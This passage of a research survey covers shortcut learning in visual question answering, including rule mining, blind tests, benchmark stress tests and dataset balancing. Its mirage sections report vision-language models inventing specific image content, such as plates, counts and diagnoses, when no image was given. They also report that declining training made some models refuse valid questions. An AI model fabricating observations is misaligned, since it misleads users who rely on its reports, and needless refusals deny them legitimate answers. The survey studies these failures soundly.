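The 90% share needs some care, since there are many more ways to combine words with objects than to combine words alone. The most confident rule that matches an example is multimodal in 92% of cases, which is more informative. Even this figure may be somewhat too high, because a long condition that fits only eight examples can reach 100% confidence by luck much more easily than a short one that fits hundreds. The racket rule is well supported by comparison, and its confidence was slightly higher on the validation data.

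### Accuracy where the rules fail

Dancette and colleagues used the rules to divide the 214,354 validation questions. They call 147,681 of them easy because at least one matching rule gives the correct answer. Another 63,298 are counterexamples, where rules match but all give a wrong answer, as with the question about the soccer field behind the racket. They left out the remaining 3,375 questions, which match no rule. Anyone can apply the resulting test, VQA-CE, to a model trained on the ordinary data without retraining it.

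The table gives accuracy in percent. "Combined rules" is a program that chooses the answer by a vote among the matching rules, weighted by each rule's confidence. SAN, UpDown, BLOCK and ViLBERT are models that receive both the question and the image.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Image-only | 23.7 | 33.6 | 1.6 |
| Question-only | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
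| SAN | 55.6 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

The rules score zero on the counterexamples by construction. On the other questions they do well for a program that ignores word order and the position of objects, and their overall score almost equals the question-only network's. The four full models are about 30 points less accurate on the counterexamples than overall.

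Part of this loss is unrelated to shortcuts. An example counts as easy if at least one matching rule gives the right answer, which happens often when only two answers are likely. Most yes/no questions are therefore in the easy set, while questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why", which are harder for any model, tend to be counterexamples. In the 2015 paper, the best model scored 80.5% on yes/no questions and 43.1% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. Some counterexamples also result from detector errors, such as labeling a scooter as a skateboard, but the researchers inspected counterexamples and found that only a minority were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

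Comparisons between models avoid much of this difficulty, since all of them answer the same questions. BLOCK beats UpDown by 0.4 points overall, but it gains a point on the easy questions and loses a point on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK's more complex way of combining the question with the image makes it better at capturing shortcuts. ViLBERT is better on both sets, perhaps because of its pretraining.

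The best evidence that models use particular rules comes from checking their answers one rule at a time. The rule "what + sport + this + skateboard → skateboarding" matches 31 validation questions and is wrong on four of them. At least one of those four was about the clothes of a man wearing a basketball outfit. UpDown and ViLBERT both answered "skateboarding" to all 31 questions, including those four. The question-only model never did, and mostly answered "baseball", so UpDown and ViLBERT must have taken the answer from the image.

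Dancette and colleagues found similar total agreement for ten other rules, including the one that predicts "wii" from a controller. They had searched for the rules with the highest agreement, so these are extreme cases and do not show how often models follow rules in general. Most of the evidence that a model follows a rule also comes from the few questions where the rule is wrong, since a model that reasons correctly would agree with the rule on the others.

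### Why bias-reduction methods barely helped

By 2021 researchers had published many training methods meant to make VQA models rely less on answer priors. They had developed most of them on VQA-CP, which rearranges the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Dancette and colleagues applied seven of these methods to the UpDown model. The methods were reported to raise accuracy on VQA-CP by about 5 to 20 points. When UpDown was trained on the ordinary data, they changed its accuracy on the VQA-CE counterexamples by between −1.7 and +0.5 points.

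RandImg raised accuracy on the counterexamples the most, from 33.9% to 34.4%, but lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. LfF, which was not designed for VQA-CP, gained 0.4 points with no loss of overall accuracy. LMH+CSS gained about as much but lowered accuracy on the easy questions by 14.6 points.

One reason is that most of the methods exploit how VQA-CP was built. If a common training answer is certain to be rare in the test set, a model can improve its score by avoiding that answer, without making better use of the image. This doesn't work on the ordinary validation data. Another reason is that the methods mainly target priors based on the question, whereas most of the mined rules also involve an object. A model trained to rely less on the words "what sport" may still rely just as much on the racket in the image.

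*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) tested this second explanation more directly, with a separate test for each of nine types of shortcut. Four types use only language, such as the type of question or a keyword. Two use a single object or a pair of objects in the image, and three combine language with an object.

To find the keyword in each question, they measured how strongly each word *w* goes with the correct answer *a*:

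MI(*w*, *a*) = log [ *K* · f(*w*, *a*) / (f(*w*) · f(*a*)) ].

Here f is the number of examples that contain the word, the answer, or the two together, and *K* is the total number of examples. Suppose "banana" occurs in 1,000 of 400,000 questions, "yellow" is the answer to 8,000, and 500 have both. Chance would produce 20 examples with both, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 500/20, or 25. The word with the highest value becomes the keyword, and a similar calculation selects the key object.

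Si and colleagues then grouped the test questions by the keyword, object, or combination that defined the shortcut. In groups with an uneven distribution of answers, they kept only the questions with rare answers. For example, they would keep a question about the color of a green banana but remove one about a yellow banana.

The LMH method improved UpDown on only a few of the nine tests, and the other methods aimed at particular shortcuts also did not help consistently. A good score on VQA-CP therefore shows at most that a model relies less on one type of shortcut.

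### Searching for correlations that nobody listed

Rule mining can detect the racket shortcut without anyone suspecting it in advance, but it can only find rules among the entries in its rows. For instance, a detector with 1,600 object labels has no label for black-and-white photographs. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that takes its vocabulary from automatically written captions instead.

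They applied it to image retrieval, not question answering. The models they audited, such as CLIP, output a number for how well an image matches a text rather than an answer, and a search engine can use these numbers to rank images. They therefore checked which features are more common among the top-ranked images than they should be.

SPELUNKA first has a captioning model describe every image in a collection. A language model extracts short phrases from the captions, such as "window" or "plaid shirt", and a clustering step merges phrases with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". The audited model then ranks the images for a query. For each phrase *e*, the program computes

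Δ(*e*) = share of top-ranked images with *e* − share of all images with *e*.

It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the images to estimate how much Δ varies by chance. The researchers report a phrase if the 95% interval excludes zero and, in most of their analyses, if the difference is at least five percentage points.

A captioning model has biases of its own, and Parent and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these don't reverse the result. Suppose that the captions mention a smile in a share α of the images that show one and, wrongly, in a share β of those that do not. If the true share of smiling images is *p*, the expected share of captions with a smile is

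α*p* + β(1 − *p*) = β + (α − β)*p*.

Subtracting the share for all images from the share for the top-ranked ones cancels the first β and leaves (α − β) times the true difference. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 12. The measured difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign as long as α is larger than β.

The proof assumes the error rates are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. If the captioning model mentions smiles more readily in brightly lit photographs, and the audited model ranks those photographs higher, smiles could seem overrepresented when they are not. The guarantee is also weak for small samples. With 100 top-ranked images out of 2,000, the formula in the paper guarantees the correct sign with 95% probability only if the expected measured difference exceeds about 15 points. Smaller differences have to be judged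 with the resampling test.

The researchers searched FairFace, a collection of portraits, for "person". Among the images that the model AIMV2 ranked highest, captions mentioned an Asian woman 19 points more often than in the whole collection, an Asian man 17 points more often, and smiling 12 points more often. Every image shows a person, so none of these features should have affected the ranking. AIMV2 also favored smiling faces for the query "good".

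Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" search on a second collection of faces to check that such results reflect the models and not one set of photographs. Of the 15 differences they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections. The exception was in one of the CLIP models, where smiling was 9 points too rare in the first collection and 2 points too common in the second.

They also tested the search on a correlation they could control. They turned a random half of a set of television photographs gray and ranked all the photographs with CLIP for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was gray, and SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the feature with the largest difference. This shows that SPELUNKA can find a strong effect that no object label would cover, but the test doesn't measure how many weaker effects it misses.

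Parent and colleagues also used the phrases that SPELUNKA found to predict which images CLIP would place in its top 5%. With 16 phrases, the predictions were better than those from four earlier methods. With only two phrases, the result for jewelry was barely above chance, and three of the earlier methods did better. A phrase that predicts the ranking is not necessarily spurious. For example, "ring" may predict a high rank for "jewelry" because rings are jewelry. The researchers leave it to people to judge which phrases are spurious.

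One could make the same comparison on VQA data by taking all the photographs that accompany "What sport" questions and checking which phrases are more common when the answer is "tennis". These would presumably include both "racket" and "tennis court", and someone would still have to decide which a model may rely on. SpuriVerse, a benchmark for vision-language models, narrows the search by starting from questions that a model answered wrongly.

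## Tests that withhold the image

Rule mining and caption searches can only find correlations among the features they record, but a blind test doesn't require a list of features. The model receives the question and any answer options without the image, and its accuracy, called the blind score, measures how well it can answer from the text alone. The sighted score is its accuracy on the same questions with the image.

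Researchers run blind tests in two ways. They can train a question-only model on the dataset, which measures what a model can learn from the dataset's questions and answers alone. Or they can test a trained vision-language model without the image, which measures what it can answer using the text and knowledge it acquired elsewhere.

### Early baselines

Question-only models did well from the start. On DAQUAR, a small early dataset about indoor scenes, the best question-only model in *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) scored 17.15%, and the best model with images scored 19.43%. The question-only model also beat people who answered without the images by more than nine percentage points.

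*Visual7W* (2015) offers four answer options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. An LSTM network scored 46.2% without the image and 52.1% with it. People scored 35.3% without the image and 96.6% with it. Seeing the image therefore raised people's accuracy by about 61 points and the network's by about 6.

The network's scores with and without the image cover slightly different sets of questions, because only the score with the image includes questions whose options are regions of the image. The image added 13 points on "where" questions but only about 2 on "when" and "how" questions. Removing the question instead of the image also made little difference to accuracy. On "why" questions, the network scored 51.3% with both, 49.1% without the image and 47.5% without the question. It had the answer options in all three cases, and these probably revealed much of the answer.

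A model may score only slightly higher with the image than without it because the questions don't require the image or because the model uses it poorly. The human scores show that most Visual7W questions do require the image, so the network's poor use of it must explain much of its small gain.

Recent benchmarks differ widely in how many questions models can answer without the image. According to *MMGist* (2026), text-only accuracy reaches 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models that answered 40–69% of the basic questions with the image answered only 5–9% without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on material from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five answered correctly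 without the image, and the gain from adding it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across domains. The 46.1% is a generous count, though, because at least one of five independent random guessers would be right on 76% of four-option questions.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues found that today's models often describe an image when none is provided, and they call this behavior a mirage. These models could instead report that the image is missing, which a question-only model of 2015 had no way to do.

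The researchers measured mirages with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions without images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to license plates. They added "Answer based on the image" to questions that also made sense without one and sent the rest without further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

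The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models of late 2025. All of them produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

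The judging rule is somewhat broader than the definition because it also counts a bare answer that describes nothing. The rate also depends on how people access the model. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, but the rates became similar when the researchers added a line stating that the message had one attachment.

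### How much of the score remains

Phantom-0 measures how often models respond as if they had an image, but not whether their answers would be marked correct. To measure that, Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and general video. VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medical examinations. The prompts were the same with and without the images, so the models were told to analyze a picture even when they had none.

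For each model and benchmark, the researchers computed

mirage score = blind score / sighted score × 100%.

When the images were withheld, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks toward the top of that range.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark they paired, the score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts for B-Clean, their method for filtering benchmarks, partly contradict this. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, so the gain was again larger than the score without images. The claim does hold for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on all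 three benchmarks for which the paper lists counts.

The ratio itself is also easy to misread because it gives credit for random guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% with the image and 42% without it on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 42/60, or 70%. But random guessing would earn 25% in either condition. The share of the above-chance score that remains without the image is

(blind − chance) / (sighted − chance) = (42 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 17/35 ≈ 49%.

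The distortion is larger with fewer options. The VQA-RAD test consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it got no information from the text. Some of the high values for medical benchmarks may come from this distortion.

Correcting for chance weakens the finding but does not remove it. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on MicroVQA without images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score (the ratio of the two) of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing among five options from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%.

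Neither figure is the share of sighted answers that came from the text. In the example with scores of 60% and 42%, the questions the model answers correctly in both conditions could make up anywhere from 2% to 42% of the test. Measuring this overlap requires comparing the answers question by question.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions and answers without any X-rays. On a test set that the benchmark's makers keep private, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average score by more than 10%.

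Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the language model came out about nine months before the benchmark. The model had probably learned how ReXVQA's makers phrase questions and choose wrong options. The radiologists had the X-rays but, unlike the model, had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how hard X-rays are to read, but it shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without reading any X-rays.

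The text-only model also wrote explanations that resembled the benchmark's and were sometimes indistinguishable from them. A plausible explanation of what an X-ray shows is therefore poor evidence that a model used the X-ray.

### Blind scores depend on the instructions

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without comment. They tested only GPT-5.1, on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy was lower on all three when the instructions mentioned the missing image and asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

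They infer that a model has at least two ways of answering, and that openly asking it to guess triggers a more cautious one that uses fewer of the hidden patterns. This is possible, but the instruction also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, and the experiment did not examine the model's internal workings. Whatever the explanation, a designer who removes only the questions that a model can guess on request may leave in others that it can answer without the image. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images also rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests the model had learned something about these datasets.

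Refusals lower a model's blind score, which is its score without the image, because most scoring rules count them as wrong. A missing image may also impair a model that usually receives one. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares the vision-language model LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on ordinary text-only exam questions. LLaVA consistently did worse. A low blind score may therefore mean that the model handles the missing image badly, even though the text contains enough information to answer.

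### Blind success does not mean the image is ignored

A model's blind score, meaning its score when the image is withheld, does not show how the model uses the image when it has one. Similarly, a person who can guess a refrigerator's height without a photograph can still measure it from one.

Researchers in text inference had met the same problem. There, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. On the SNLI dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, asked whether the model given both sentences also relied on the hypothesis alone.

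They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. They edited the premise so that the girl was riding the ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and fail. The full model was right at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% of the time for the sixth. It was therefore using the premise in most cases, even though its training data often made the premise unnecessary.

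This result does not hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and concludes that some models given the full input still rely on cues in one part of it.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept each yes/no question the same and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, but only 22% when the correct answer stayed the same, so the content of the X-ray influenced its answers. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image.

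Accuracy can hide this difference. For one block of 452 questions, the correct answer is always "yes". A text-only model that usually answers "yes" scored 91.8% on them, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4-26B. The text-only model's high score does not show whether Gemma-4-26B used the X-rays.

A blind score of zero is also inconclusive. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about the presence of a finding, as a careful system should. When given the X-ray of a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct, it still kept 46% of its previously correct answers.

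### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training may not teach a model to use the image. During training, the loss for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss that exceeds the best possible loss by

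H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and the second is the uncertainty once the image is known too. The difference is how much information the image adds.

That amount is small when the question already makes one answer very likely. In the snow example, "white" is correct for 91% of the training questions. If the other 9% all had the same answer, the uncertainty would be 0.44 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for an evenly balanced yes/no question. Even perfect use of the image could then lower the average loss on these questions by at most 0.44 bits.

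The formula shows that a model with a low training loss may still be ignoring the image. It does not prove that a model will do so, because training still gives a small reward for using the image. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that training tends toward the text because the language model has already been trained on so much text.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalizes a model for answering questions about them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model then answers as it would for the image most likely to accompany the question. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. Overall, the model diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. This would fit the proposal, because people tend to collect and ask about images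 that show something noteworthy.

To change this behavior, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on additional examples with blank or wrong images, for which the correct response was to decline. In 15 versions of ten models, the mirage rate on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the training also led four versions of one model to decline 3.5–25% of the questions that came with the right image.

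A model trained to decline questions when the image is missing would score much lower in a blind test, even though the benchmark's questions would be just as easy to guess. A single model's blind score therefore reflects both the model's tendency to answer without an image and how easy the questions are to guess.

### Answering from text or inventing an image

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the wording without forming any visual content, which the paper calls textual bias, or it may form an internal representation of a "spurious image" and answer from that. Better-written questions could prevent mirages caused by textual bias but might not affect those caused by spurious images.

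The researchers first labeled the responses the model gave with the image by comparing each one with its response to the same question without the image. They labeled a response mirage-like if both versions gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model had declined to answer without the image. They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

They then reworded each question four times and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of response apart.

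On VQA-RAD, linear probes of this kind were 75% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% accurate for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was lower on the other two benchmarks, at 57–68%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored about 60% on VQA-RAD, so the activations contained information beyond the wording.

The lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA led the researchers to suspect that these benchmarks mix two kinds of mirage. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like VQA-RAD examples had questions that a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question itself helps the model find the correct answer *a*:

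PHI = log P(*a* | question) − log P(*a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis2.5-2B, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question alone made the correct answer less probable. The researchers argue that if the model still gives the same answer with and without the image, a spurious image is a more likely source of that answer than the text.

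The labels make this hard to confirm. A model may answer "no" to a question about a fracture without seeing an X-ray, and give the same answer after correctly reading a normal X-ray. If the two responses are also worded similarly, the second is labeled mirage-like. Probes trained only on questions that need the image, or only on questions that don't, were no more accurate, so this test also failed to separate the proposed causes. The researchers present the two causes as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require experiments that alter the activations directly.

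### Training on the test set

Withholding the image from a finished model shows what it can already answer, but not what a model could learn from a benchmark's own regularities. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure the latter. Most recent benchmarks come without training data, so the method trains a text-only model on part of the test set itself:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
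2. Train the language model Qwen2-7B on four of the folds, using only the questions, answer options and correct answers.
3. Test it on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat this with a fresh copy of the model until each fold has been the test fold once.
5. Subtract the score that Qwen2-7B gets on the same questions without this training, its zero-shot score.

Each copy of the model answers only questions that were not in its training data, so memorizing answers cannot help. Multiple-choice questions are scored by the probability the model gives to the correct option, and numerical questions earn partial credit for close answers. The final subtraction removes what the model already knew, leaving what it learned from the benchmark.

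The table gives the scores in percent, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions were generated from templates. Simple counts reveal regularities in both. In CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and bookcases in none of 42. In VSI-Bench, "2" is a frequent answer to counting questions, some objects usually appear early or late in a video, and room sizes cluster around typical values. For questions about an object's size, Brown and colleagues trained a simpler program that is easier to inspect.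 It relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object, and some types, such as dishwashers, hardly vary in size.

MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many subjects, shows the opposite pattern. Training on its other folds barely helped, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. GPT-4o's success must come mainly from general knowledge. In line with this, larger language models had higher blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

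Comparing VSI-Bench with MMStar shows that an ordinary blind test can miss a difference that appears after training. MMStar had already been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the image. Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% zero-shot on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would look about equally safe from a blind test alone. After training, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench.

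These regularities also affect models that never train on the test set. Brown and colleagues used the VSI-Bench templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them with the videos. The model's VSI-Bench score then rose by 20.4 points with videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the gain with videos is weak evidence of better spatial reasoning.

The gains depend on how the test is scored and how the data is split. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often failed to answer in the required format and received chance credit. If those answers count as wrong, the gain is 18.4 points instead of 13.1. On MMMU, counting how often the model's top choice is correct gives a gain of 5.4 instead of −0.7. The VSI-Bench result is more stable. Random folds can put questions about the same room in both the training and the test data, but keeping each room in a single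 fold only lowered the gain to 17.0. A small gain does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger text-only model might find more.

### Withholding all but one image

Some questions come with several images and are meant to require comparing them, but a model might answer from just one. A blind test would not detect this, because it removes all the images, including the useful one.

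In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks for questions that can be answered from just one of their images or from the text alone. They first removed 545 items that four models could all answer from one image, regardless of the order of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then examined the rest independently, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough for 21.2% of the items, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. In MaRVL, a benchmark of statements about pairs of images, these two groups together made up 55.8% of the items.

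They then tested 23 models with all images visible, with one visible and the others gray, and with all of them gray. For each model they computed a recovery ratio:

ρ = (one-image score − text-only score) / (all-image score − text-only score).

If a model scores 40% from the text, 55% with one image and 60% with all of them, ρ is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.75. Unlike the mirage score, this ratio excludes what the model can guess or infer from the text. The median ρ was 0.78 for items that Cho and colleagues had removed because one image or the question alone was enough to answer them, and 0.18 for items they kept. They sorted the items by this property, so a gap is expected, but it confirms that the sorting also works for models that were not used to do it.

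On the items that Cho and colleagues kept, 75–85% of the wrong answers that three models gave with all images visible were answers that the same model had also given with a single image visible. Wrong options chosen at random would match in 46–53% of cases. The excess remained after they excluded answers that the model also gave from text alone. This suggests that the models often rely on one image even when the question requires more. A match on any single item does not prove this, because a model that misreads one photograph may make the same mistake when comparing all of them.

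### Shortcuts that need the image

No test that removes the whole image can detect a multimodal shortcut. The racket rule, for example, depends on detecting a racket in the photograph. A model that follows it would therefore score very well with the image and badly without it on questions that match the rule, just like a model that recognizes the sport.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) constructs an extreme case from the SNLI text inference data by hiding the correct label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word identifies the label by itself, so in the strictest version a model that receives only one sentence cannot do better than chance. But given both, it can combine the words and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

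A model can score much higher with images than without them and still rely on a shortcut. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, scores fell to 5–9% without images, which shows that those models needed the images to answer. But they could have needed them only to find an object associated with the answer, such as a racket.

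## Repairing realistic datasets by balancing, re-splitting and filtering

Someone who finds a shortcut in a dataset can add examples that contradict it, re-split the data so that models relying on it score lower, or delete the questions that can be answered with it. VQA researchers started by adding examples. For yes/no questions about cartoon scenes, Zhang and colleagues had asked people to edit a scene until the answer changed. Nobody could edit photographs that freely in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph that gave the same question a different answer.

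### Pairing each question with a second photograph

For each image in the 2015 dataset, Goyal and colleagues used a convolutional network to find the 24 most similar COCO photographs. A worker then chose one for which a question about the original image still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?", for example, requires a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the first version.

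A question-only model gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. But only about 70% of the original questions have a second photograph with a different answer. For 22%, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 similar ones. Often the object was too small for those photographs to include it, or the alternative answer was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow, so the method can fail where a prior is strongest. For about another 9%, the ten workers gave the same answer for the new photograph as for the original.

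Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the original and on the balanced data. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the training data named before the test data. "Half" means a balanced training set about as large as the original.

| Model | Original → original | Original → balanced | Half balanced → balanced | Full balanced → balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
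| LSTM with image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Models trained on the original data lost six to seven points on the balanced test. The loss was largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Priors may not explain the whole loss, because the paired photographs look alike and the models had to detect small differences between them. Training on the same amount of balanced data recovered about two of MCB's six lost points. Training on the full balanced set recovered about five, so much of the recovery came from having more data.

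The pairs also allow a more direct test. The attention model HieCoAtt, trained on the original data, gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and answered both correctly in 13.5%. After training on balanced data, it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and answered both correctly in 17.7%.

Balancing weakened the answer priors but did not remove them. The entropy of the answers to each type of question, a measure of their uncertainty, rose by 56% on average. A question-only model trained on all the balanced data still scored 43.0%, and a similar model scored 67% on the yes/no questions of the official test set. The scoring rule explains some of the 67%, since always answering "yes" scored 61% on those questions. The balanced pairs also do little about multimodal shortcuts such as the racket rule, which has 98% confidence in this balanced edition.

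### Can a dataset be balanced completely?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing would be enough, citing VQA v2 as one example. They describe an arms race in language research, in which dataset makers remove the correlations that current models exploit and larger models then find subtler ones. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense whose makers had filtered out easy examples, accuracy rose from 47% at release to 93%.

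One argument about the limits of balancing uses a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still score 100% by memorizing the pairs of words, but it will then misread "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Removing every shortcut would therefore require balancing pairs of words too and, by the same reasoning, longer combinations.

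The XOR function shows where this leads. Its output is 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same:

(0, 0) → 0, (0, 1) → 1, (1, 0) → 1, (1, 1) → 0.

Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding each pair again with the opposite output, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, in any text dataset whose longest text has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words makes all labels equally likely for every text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing can remove all the shortcuts and still leave enough to learn from.

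Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. People rely on default assumptions when the context is incomplete. The best answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" is the current president, unless the context is the year 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. A model that never learned the default would have nothing to fall back on. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would prefer models not to learn.

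Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is sound against the goal of removing every correlation, but VQA v2 had a narrower aim. It balances answers against the question alone and keeps the combination of question and image, which carries the information a model should use, so even perfect pairing would leave plenty to learn. The argument does apply to multimodal shortcuts such as the racket rule. Like the intended reasoning, that rule combines words with visual content, so balancing every such combination would remove both. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalization.

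Another reply is to balance only selected correlations, as Eisenstein recommends. Even his small artificial language of restaurant reviews is fully balanced only if several probabilities have exact values, and a larger grammar has more such conditions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* adds that the effect of balancing depends on the feature. If a feature is irrelevant, like a film director's name in a review, a model trained on balanced data should do equally well whatever the name. This does not follow for a word such as "not", whose effect on the answer depends on other words. By this reasoning, balancing is better suited to the racket than to the word "snow", which a model needs.

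Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let models abstain. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for interpreting its output all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. A model that must choose a label loses nothing by following a weak correlation. One example can't show how common the problem is, but standard VQA scoring creates the same incentive because a refusal scores no higher than a wrong guess.

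### Generated questions and rare answers

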